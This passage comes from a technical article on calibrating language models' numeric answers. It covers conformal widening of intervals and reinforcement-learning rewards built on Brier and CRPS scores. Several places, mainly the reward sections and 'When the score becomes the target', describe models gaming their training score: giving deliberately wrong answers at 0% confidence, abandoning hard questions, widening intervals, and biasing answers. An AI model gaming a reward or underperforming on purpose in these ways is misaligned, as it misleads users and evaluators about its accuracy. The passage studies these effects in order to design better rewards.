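3. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that distance. An interval from 6.0 to 7.0 becomes 4.8 to 8.2.

This works because a tenth country from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the ten distances. In 8 cases out of 10, its distance is therefore no larger than the eighth-smallest of the first nine, and the widened interval contains its reference value. This holds even if the distances don't follow a bell curve or the model is poor. If the eighth distance had been negative, the same steps would have narrowed the intervals.

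Adding 1.2 points to each end more than triples the width of the interval from 2.5 to 3.5, but widens the one from 20 to 24 by only 60%. Hobor and colleagues instead scaled the correction to each interval's width. They divided the distance between the model's estimate and the reference value by this width, then used the appropriate quantile of these ratios. If the estimates in the table are the midpoints, the eighth-smallest ratio is 1.1, so each new interval extends 1.1 times its original width on either side of its midpoint. An interval from 6.0 to 7.0 becomes 5.4 to 7.6. This version is better if the model gives wider intervals when its errors are larger. It can't correct an interval of zero width, such as "46 to 46".

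Higher nominal levels require more questions. At 95%, nine questions give $k = 10$, but there is no tenth distance, so only an infinite interval would keep the guarantee. The minimum is 19 questions at 95% and 99 at 99%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 for 95% intervals, which is too few. They had at most 30 questions for each combination of model, reasoning effort and dataset. With 19 to 38 questions, the formula selects the largest ratio at 95%, so one bad miss determines the width of every later interval.

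### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of held-out questions as well as over new questions, so the true coverage after adjustment depends on which held-out questions the evaluator drew. With nine held-out questions, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%. With 500, the standard deviation is less than 2 points.

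Average coverage can also hide differences between topics. If widened 90% intervals contain 98% of the values on economics and 82% of those on health, the guarantee can hold on average, but a hospital using the health intervals gets only 82% coverage. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found such differences between medical subjects on multiple-choice questions, where the method returns a set of options instead of an interval. Average coverage met the target in every setting. But when the method narrowed the options to one for a Qwen model, that option was right less often than the target, even though users would probably trust those answers most.

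The evaluator can calculate a separate correction for each topic that has enough held-out questions. Hobor and colleagues warn that a topic's correction can still be wrong for groups within that topic.

The guarantee also requires the held-out and new questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A correction based on well-documented countries may therefore fail for obscure ones. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines which guarantees still hold when a model's settings differ from those used for the correction. The correction method works at any temperature, but the evaluator should repeat it after changing the temperature, prompt or model version.

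Widening the intervals doesn't remove a bias, because the procedure moves both ends outwards equally. Four of the five misses in the table were too low. If most misses in a larger sample are also too low, the evaluator should estimate the bias on one set of questions, shift the intervals, and then calculate the widening on another set.

### Training on confidence without losing accuracy

In *reinforcement learning*, a program rewards a model's answers and adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward is the negative of a proper score, a model gets the best expected reward by reporting its uncertainty honestly. But under the Brier score alone, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

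Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore added a reward for correctness:

$$\text{reward} = c-(q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states $p$, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. An answer that is more likely to be right therefore always earns more. With the Brier term alone, an honest model that is 70% sure expects −0.21, while a deliberate mistake earns 0.

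They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. They measured *calibration error* by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a calibration error of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.03. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence only reduced calibration error to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

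The benefit carried over only partly to other questions. On six other datasets, including SimpleQA, the average calibration error was 0.40 for the original model, 0.46 after training on correctness, and 0.21 after training on the combined reward.

The weight on the Brier term is important. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, trained a smaller Qwen model on similar questions with several rewards. Its accuracy afterwards was:

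| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the Brier term changes the expected reward to $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is below one half. The model then earns more reward by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Accuracy fell proportionally most on hard questions, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

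For numeric claims, the combined reward ignores the size of an error, as right-or-wrong marking does. It can also teach a model to give biased answers. For the lognormal belief from earlier sections, which has a median of 100, and a tolerance of 2 either way, the response with the highest expected reward is about 78, with a confidence of about 4%. A model that learned to respond this way would be perfectly calibrated, but most of its answers would be too low.

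*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the reward to several answers, each with its own confidence. On medical cases with more than one plausible diagnosis, a model trained this way named an average of 0.77 correct diagnoses per set of three. A model trained to give one answer averaged 0.65 across three separate answers. For a question with a numeric answer, three guesses with confidences would give a rough distribution, but the reward would still give no credit for a near miss.

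### Rewarding several answers as one distribution

CRPS doesn't need a separate correctness term, because the score already includes distance from the truth. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (Park, Chae and colleagues, May 2026) uses it to train models that give only point answers. The method samples 12 answers to each question, treats them as one distribution and calculates its CRPS. Each answer's reward is the amount by which the CRPS would worsen without that answer.

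In one example, the truth is 5 and a model answers 3, 4 and 8. The CRPS of the three answers is 0.89, and lower is better. Removing the 8 raises the CRPS to 1.25, so the credit for that answer is the difference, 0.36.

| Answer | Reward from squared error | Reward from effect on CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 |
| 8 | −9 | 0.36 |

Squared error penalizes the answer of 8 most, but CRPS gives it the same reward as the 4 because it is the only answer above the true value. Training on squared error teaches a model to repeat its mean answer, while training on CRPS rewards it for keeping its answers spread out when it is uncertain.

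The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to predict the running time of graphics-chip programs, the peak memory use of Python programs and three properties of molecules. They compared the CRPS reward with a squared-error reward and with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the correct number as text. These are the CRPS values on test questions, scaled within each task:

| Task | Fine-tuning | Squared-error reward | CRPS reward |
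|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | **0.307** | 0.411 | 0.339 |
| Memory use | 0.071 | 0.072 | **0.070** |
| Solubility in water | 0.307 | 0.296 | **0.279** |
| Hydration energy | 0.460 | 0.478 | **0.420** |
| Lipophilicity | 0.505 | 0.561 | **0.498** |

The CRPS reward also improved point answers, which the researchers obtained by averaging 32 samples. The typical error for hydration energy was 2.36 kcal/mol with the CRPS reward, compared with 2.76 with fine-tuning and 1.48 for a specialised model that uses the molecules' three-dimensional structure. Adding a bonus for varied answers to the squared-error reward helped less, so spread alone doesn't explain the gains.

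On running times, the model trained on CRPS had a worse CRPS than the fine-tuned one. The CRPS-trained model's answers were closer together, so it did badly on a few difficult programs. Without the worst 2% of cases, its CRPS was slightly better than the fine-tuned model's.

Park and colleagues report that 90% intervals missed their target coverage by an average of 3 percentage points after CRPS training, 15 after fine-tuning and 42 after squared-error training. They rescaled every model's spread before measuring coverage, so these figures don't describe the raw answers. On running times, the truth lay between the lowest and highest of the 12 raw answers in 53.6% of cases with the CRPS reward, up from 37.7%. This would happen in 11 of 13 cases, or 85%, if the truth came from the same distribution as the answers, so the model was still overconfident before rescaling.

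### Correctness, Brier and CRPS on the same task

*GPU Forecasters* (Khan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares three rewards for training gpt-oss-20b to predict how much faster one version of a graphics-chip program will run than another. The model reads both versions and assigns probabilities to eight ordered ranges of speedup. The first reward is for giving the most probability to the right range, and the other two add either a Brier or a CRPS term to it. The researchers tested the training on 480 programs.

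They measured how much of the best available speedup a user would find by running only the programs the model ranked highest. They also measured calibration error, and the average distance between the measured speedup and the range the model considered most likely. The changes from the untrained model were:

| Reward | Speedup found (82.9% before) | Calibration error (0.441 before) | Forecast error (0.643 before) |
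|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | −1.3 points | −0.031 | +0.118 |
| Correctness and CRPS | −1.1 points | −0.025 | +0.100 |
| Correctness and Brier | +2.1 points | −0.106 | +0.130 |

The Brier reward had the best results on the first two measures, which surprised the researchers because it ignores how far apart the ranges are. The differences in speedup are weak evidence, since the untrained model's result had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over three runs. The improvement in calibration is much larger than the variation between runs, and so is the rise in forecast error under all three rewards.

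When the researchers combined the terms, they divided CRPS by seven, the number of boundaries between ranges, which may have put it at a disadvantage. A model that is certain of a range next to the right one loses 1 point under Brier but only 0.14 under CRPS, while the correctness reward is worth 1 point in both cases. The CRPS term therefore gave the model little reason to spread its probability over neighbouring ranges.

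The measures also didn't test what CRPS rewards. Forecast error uses only the most likely range, but the median range is better for minimising absolute error. Calculating the CRPS of all the trained models' forecasts would be a fairer test.

### When the score becomes the target

A model trained on interval scores could learn to give intervals that are too wide. Suppose its belief is a normal distribution centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 5. Its honest 90% interval then runs from 91.8 to 108.2 and has an expected score of 20.6. Moving both ends inwards by 4.1 worsens the expected score to 31.3, but moving them outwards by the same amount worsens it only to 25.1. A model that can't judge its own uncertainty precisely therefore has a reason to err towards wider intervals. Tan and colleagues saw a similar effect with stated confidence. Among rewards that all favour honesty in theory,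 those that punished overconfidence more heavily tended to produce less confident models.

A model that gives every answer the same interval width can look well calibrated. Suppose half the questions are easy, with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, and half are hard, with a standard deviation of 10. An interval of 12.8 either side of every answer covers 100% of the easy questions and 80% of the hard ones, or 90% overall. Its average interval score is 35.1, worse than the 22.7 for 90% intervals matched to each kind of question. Rewarding coverage alone would not train the model to distinguish between the two kinds.

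Training can also make a model overconfident. Once it has memorised the answer to a training question, it gets the best CRPS by stating that answer with no spread. If it sees the same questions many times, it may learn to be certain and carry that certainty over to questions it can't answer. Park and colleagues limited this risk by choosing the version of each model that did best on separate validation questions.

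A model trained only on 90% intervals might give the same range when a user asks for a 50% or 99% interval, because the training score depends only on the 5% and 95% quantiles. The small models in Epstein and colleagues' tests did this even without such training. Varying the level between training questions, or scoring several quantiles at once, would reward the model for adjusting its range to the requested level. Evaluators should then test it at levels it didn't see in training.

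Good scores may also fail to carry over to ordinary writing. Park and colleagues had their models write a single number in a box, Khan and colleagues had theirs fill in a form with eight probabilities, and Damani and colleagues had theirs put a confidence between tags. None of these studies tested whether the trained models became more careful with figures in a paragraph. A model could state a sensible interval when a prompt asks for one and still write "exports were 41.3 billion" in a report without indicating any uncertainty. Tan and colleagues describe a method closer to normal use, in which a model attaches a confidence to every sentence it writes. But that method scores each sentence as right or wrong, so the reward doesn't depend on how far off a number is.
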